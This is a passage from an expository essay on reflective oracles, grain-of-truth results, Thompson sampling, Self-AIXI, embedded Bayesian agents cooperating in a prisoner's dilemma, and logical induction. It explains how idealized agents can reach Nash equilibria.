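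Fallenstein and colleagues also give a proof that, unlike this one, shows how to find the oracle for a finite set of *n* queries. It requires that each program consult the oracle at most *B* times, and only about queries in the set. They turn the queries into a game with *n*(2*B* + 1) players, so ten queries with up to three consultations each need 70 players. One player per query represents the oracle's answer. Others copy that player's odds to supply repeated answers, and the rest keep the copies' odds equal to the original's by playing a variant of matching pennies against them. Any method that finds a Nash equilibrium of this game also finds the oracle's answers.

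### How best responses become a Nash equilibrium

An agent with two actions can find the better one with a single query. Scale its payoffs to lie between 0 and 1, and let *u*₁ and *u*₀ be its expected payoffs from actions 1 and 0. Now let *E* be a program that outputs 1 with probability

(*u*₁ − *u*₀ + 1)/2

The probability that *E* outputs 1 is above 1/2 exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes. To choose among more than two actions, it compares each one in turn with the best so far.

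This agent gets the five-and-ten problem right. If action 1 is to take the $10, with a payoff of 1, and action 0 is to take the $5, with a payoff of 0.5, then *E* outputs 1 with probability 0.75 and the agent takes the $10. It avoids the spurious proof because its designers gave it a separate program for what each action would cause. Fallenstein and colleagues assume such a program is available and don't explain how an agent would find one.

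Suppose Holmes and Moriarty both choose their stations this way, using the original payoffs. The oracle gives Moriarty a definite answer unless Holmes goes to Dover with probability exactly 2/5, and it gives Holmes one unless Moriarty goes there with probability 3/5. Definite answers would restart the earlier cycle of best responses, so both men must be indifferent in the only consistent solution. The oracle then sends Moriarty to Dover 3/5 of the time and Holmes 2/5 of the time, which matches von Neumann and Morgenstern's odds.

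Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, in general, the agents' actions form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle follows its rules on all the agents' queries. They also prove that for every equilibrium of a game, there is an oracle that leads the agents to play it. Even doesn't need a list of the players, because Odd is part of the world that Even's query is about.

The result also helps explain why indifferent players would use exactly the right odds. Neither Holmes nor Moriarty decides to randomize, since each follows the answer he gets from the oracle. But the definition requires the oracle to use the right odds, so we still need to explain why it would.

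### Beliefs that contain their own best responses

So far the players have known each other's programs. In a repeated game, a Bayesian player has to learn the opponent's strategy, so its initial beliefs need a grain of truth, meaning they must give the opponent's actual strategy a positive probability. This is hard to arrange when the opponent is learning too. Kalai and Lehrer's list of strategies for the prisoner's dilemma meets this condition, but Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, point out that it no longer does if tit for tat is added, because the best response may then be a strategy that isn't on the list. Longer lists, including AIXI's, usually fail in the same way.

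Leike and colleagues' solution is a list of every program that can consult one particular reflective oracle. If a program might never finish, the oracle fills in the missing part of its output. The list has three useful properties:

- **It is broad.** It includes every strategy that an ordinary program can carry out.
- **It contains its own average.** A Bayesian player forecasts by averaging over the list, giving each program some weight. The oracle makes it possible to calculate this average, so the average is on the list too.
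- **It contains a best response to that average.** The player can compare its actions by asking the oracle, as Moriarty did.

A player with these beliefs can therefore meet another player of the same kind without having ruled it out.

Leike and colleagues said that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then guarantees that players of a known repeated game approach equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, say the 2016 paper neither proved this nor constructed the strategies it needed, and wrongly required every player to know that the others were Bayesian. They supply the construction and the proof, and extend the method to games with more than two actions. If Even and Odd play matching pennies and care little about the future, they end up showing heads about half the time without being told to randomize.

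This doesn't contradict Nachbar's theorem, which requires that for every randomizing strategy a player considers, there is a related one that doesn't randomize. Wyeth and colleagues' list fails this condition because it includes a strategy that, in round *t*, uses the oracle to find out what program number *t* is likely to do and then does the opposite. Every program on the list that doesn't randomize therefore takes an action that this strategy would never take in the same round, at least once.

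The oracle also weakens Nachbar's evil twin. If Even is indifferent and follows a random answer from the oracle, the twin can consult the same oracle but gets a separate random draw, so it learns the probability of each of Even's choices but not which one Even will make.

### The exact tie that Foster and Young ruled out

Foster and Young's theorem looks like a more serious obstacle, because in their games perfectly rational players almost never face the exact tie that would let them randomize. Wyeth and colleagues give two reasons why their result is still possible.

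First, a payoff shifted at random, like those in Foster and Young's games, is almost certain to be a number that no program can calculate, even with the oracle's help. Wyeth and colleagues consider only games whose payoffs a program can calculate, so their games belong to the exceptional set, which has probability zero.

The second reason is that the oracle can create the tie. Each player's forecast averages over every program on the list, including many that may never finish, and the way the oracle counts those is flexible enough to make heads and tails exactly equally good. In Foster and Young's argument, Odd's forecast of Even couldn't depend on how much Odd likes chips. With the oracle it can, because the oracle's answers must be consistent with all programs at once, including the one that contains Odd's tastes.

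The two theorems are therefore compatible, but perfectly rational players without such an oracle still face Foster and Young's problem.

### When the players don't know the game

A grain of truth is not enough if the players also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues give an example in which Even and Odd don't know that they are playing matching pennies, or even that they have an opponent. Even keeps repeating heads, heads, tails, and Odd always shows heads, so Even wins two-thirds of the rounds. Each is almost certain that if it departed from its routine, it would never earn anything again. Odd could win every round by showing the opposite of Even's routine, but it never tries because winning a third of the rounds seems better than winning none.

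Both players can predict what will happen, and each acts optimally given its beliefs, but they never reach an equilibrium. If Odd knew the rules, it couldn't believe this forecast, because tossing a fair coin would guarantee it half the prizes on average.

Leike and colleagues solve this with Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The player repeats these steps:

1. Pick one hypothesis about the world at random, using the current probabilities.
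2. Act as if it were true for long enough to cover almost all of the future payoff that the player cares about.
3. Update the probabilities and pick again.

Eventually, Odd picks a hypothesis under which leaving its routine is harmless, leaves the routine, and finds that doing so is harmless. If all the players use Thompson sampling over a list that includes every world a program with the oracle could produce, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1. This is true for any game a program can run, even one long game that never repeats.

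The guarantee is weaker than it may appear because it only compares what a player earns with the most it could earn from its current position. If leaving the routine really did mean earning nothing ever again, a player that left would be ruined, but would count as playing optimally from then on because nothing better was available. The players may also remain wrong about how others would react in situations that never arise.

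### Answers that are right only in the end

A quantity is limit-computable if some program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge to it, even if we can't tell how close each guess is. For example, whether a given program will ever stop is limit-computable. We can run the program and guess "no" until it stops, then change the guess to "yes". The guess changes at most once, but while it is "no", we can't tell whether it will change.

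Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable. Their method searches through increasingly detailed drafts of the oracle:

1. At stage *k*, a draft covers the first *k* queries on a list of all queries, and gives the odds of each answer as a multiple of 1/2^*k*.
2. The search runs the programs in those queries for *k* steps, using the draft's answers. It rejects the draft if the results already break the oracle's rules.
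3. If a draft survives, the search looks for a more detailed version that also survives at stage *k* + 1. If there isn't one, it goes back and tries another draft.

Each stage has only finitely many drafts, so the search can go back to it only finitely many times, and the odds for any query eventually converge. The player can stop at any time and use the current draft, but cannot know whether a later stage will overturn it. The search is also impractical. Stage 10 has 1,025 possible odds for each of ten queries, which gives more than 10³⁰ possible drafts.

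A better algorithm couldn't remove the uncertainty altogether, because no program can calculate a reflective oracle's probabilities to a chosen accuracy. If one could, even to within 1/3, a second program could use the same method to calculate the probability that the oracle answers yes when asked whether the second program itself outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. It could then output 0 if the result was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. This second program doesn't randomize, so the oracle's probability of answering yes must be exactly 0 or 1. An error of up to 1/3 is too small to move either value across 1/2, so the program's output would always make the oracle's answer wrong.

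Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to show that a reflective oracle can't reliably reveal whether programs halt, because it can answer at random.

### Predicting one's own later choices

AIXI and the Bayesian players above work out the best action for every situation they might reach, which takes a huge amount of planning. In 2023 Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI, which predicts its own future behaviour instead. For each available action, it forecasts the reward it would get by taking that action and then behaving as its self-model predicts. It chooses the action with the highest forecast reward. The self-model learns from these choices, so it comes to predict that the agent will keep choosing this way.

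For this to work, Self-AIXI has to consider its own strategy possible, a condition called having a grain of truth about itself. Catt and colleagues assume this without giving a list of strategies for which it is true. Wyeth and colleagues show that it is true for the list of strategies that programs with a reflective oracle can carry out. They don't prove that Self-AIXI eventually plans as well as AIXI. That would also require a technical condition about how well the agent predicts what would follow from actions it doesn't take, and nobody has shown that any list meets it.

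Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world, so it learns only about itself from its actions and only about the world from its observations. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes embedded Bayesian agents, which have beliefs about entire universes. A universe here specifies both the agent's actions and its observations, including the effects of any other agents. The agent can use these beliefs to derive a self-model, which forecasts its next action, and an environment model, which forecasts what it will observe if it takes a given action.

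### Cooperation between similar agents

Suppose an agent is about to play the earlier prisoner's dilemma once (2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 to a lone defector and 0 to the other player). The agent considers four universes possible:

| Universe | Probability | The agent | The opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 40% | cooperates | cooperates |
| **2** | 40% | defects | defects |
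| **3** | 10% | cooperates | defects |
| **4** | 10% | defects | cooperates |

The self-model forecasts a 50% chance that the agent will cooperate. If it does cooperate, it must be in universe 1 or 3, so the opponent cooperates with probability 0.4/0.5, or 80%. If it defects, the opponent cooperates with probability 20%. Its expected payoffs are therefore

Cooperate: 0.8 × 2 = 1.6
Defect: 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4

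The agent cooperates. If it kept its beliefs about itself and its opponent separate, it would expect the opponent to cooperate 50% of the time whatever it did. Cooperating would then be worth 1 and defecting 2, so it would defect. With these payoffs, an embedded agent cooperates only if it thinks the opponent's choice is more than 75% likely to match its own.

This is evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its own action as evidence about which universe it is in. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* favours it over causal decision theory partly because it allows more cooperation and partly because current machine-learning models also estimate conditional probabilities. Neither reason would persuade a causal decision theorist, since defecting earns 1 more than cooperating whatever the opponent does.

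An agent has good reasons to believe that others resemble it. Copies of one program make the same choices, and agents that face similar problems may develop similar solutions. A preference for simple explanations also favours resemblance. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits to describe, a universe with two copies takes little more than 1,000 bits, while a universe with two unrelated programs of that length takes about 2,000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that, under a prior that gives more weight to simpler universes, the agent's strategy is always evidence about the rest of the universe. But this evidence may be weak, because there are far more ways for two agents to differ than to be identical. The proof doesn't establish that an agent would reach the 75% confidence it needs to cooperate.

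The right kind of resemblance can also help the agent learn faster. A standard limit on a Bayesian's total prediction error depends on the initial probability of the true universe. In the table, universe 1 has a probability of 40%, so if it is the true universe, the limit is −log₂ 0.4, or about 1.3 bits. With separate beliefs, its probability would be 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%, and the limit would be 2 bits. If the agents turn out to be opposites, as in universe 3, the limit is about 3.3 bits, compared with 2 bits under separate beliefs. These are only upper limits, so the actual errors may be much closer together.

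In a repeated game, embedded agents whose beliefs contain a grain of truth learn to predict their observations and their own actions. They approach what *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent best-responds to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about which agents resemble it. Like beliefs about untested threats, these beliefs can be wrong without the agent ever finding out.

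A similar difficulty arises with actions the agent has learned it won't take. The agent must always give every action, including defection, a positive probability, because otherwise the environment model would have to divide by zero. But after cooperating a thousand times, it can forecast the effects of defecting only by considering universes in which it suddenly behaves out of character, and these may be misleading in other ways too.

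Embedded agents can get their grain of truth from a reflective oracle. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also proves that they could get it from what it calls a reflective universal inductor, a predictor that can forecast universes whose inhabitants use that same predictor.

### The price of sharing an oracle

All these constructions assume that the players consult the same oracle. This is a strong assumption, because different oracles can satisfy all the rules and still give different answers. In the dropped telephone call, under one oracle the first caller rings back and the other person waits. Under another, they swap roles. Under a third, each has a 50% chance of ringing, so they get through only half the time. If the first caller uses the first oracle and the other person uses the second, both ring and both find the line engaged.

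Hu and Kaneko's caller couldn't work out from the payoffs who should ring. With a shared oracle the players know who should, but only because the oracle has already selected one of the equilibria. They share a convention without having to discuss it, and the theory doesn't explain where that convention came from.

Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that all players share an oracle is hard to justify. They find the assumption more reasonable when a single agent uses the oracle to predict both itself and its surroundings, and suggest that it might also suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind. They point out that every probability distribution over sequences of events can be calculated with some reflective oracle. So an agent that knows its opponent has a reflective oracle still knows very little about which one.

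Players could share an oracle by running the same search for one. If they used the same list of queries and tried drafts in the same order, they would eventually settle on the same answers. But if one player stopped searching earlier than the other, their drafts could recommend different equilibria. They would also have to agree on the search in advance, and if they could do that, they could agree on who should ring instead.

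### Logical induction

Logical induction, unlike a reflective oracle, could in principle run on a computer. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced it in 2016 as a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will output, before anyone has proved or disproved them. The probabilities are prices in an imaginary market, where a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement is true. Every day, the algorithm sets prices so that no trader with a quickly computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. The traders' orders must change continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees that suitable prices exist, and the algorithm can find close approximations to them.

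Suppose that every day a new contrary program reads the price of the statement that it will output 1, and outputs 1 only if that price is below 1/2. Traders could profit by buying if the price were often well below 1/2, since the statement would then come true, and by selling if it were often well above 1/2. So over time the price approaches 1/2.

A reflective oracle also gives its contrary program a 1/2 chance of outputting 1, but that forecast is exactly right because the program outputs 1 half the time. The program that reads the market price doesn't randomize. It outputs 1 if the price is 0.499 and 0 if it is 0.501, so the forecast is off by about 50 percentage points every day. Logical induction can be well calibrated on average while failing to predict any individual case, like the newspaper that alternated between two forecasts for the contrary electorate.

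Two players who run the same logical induction algorithm for the same number of days get the same prices, so they can share a forecast without a hypothetical device. But the known algorithm is far too slow to be practical, and the theory gives no general deadline by which its prices must be accurate. Garrabrant and colleagues designed it to produce beliefs, not to choose actions, and their 2016 work has no counterpart to the theorem that agents with a reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium.
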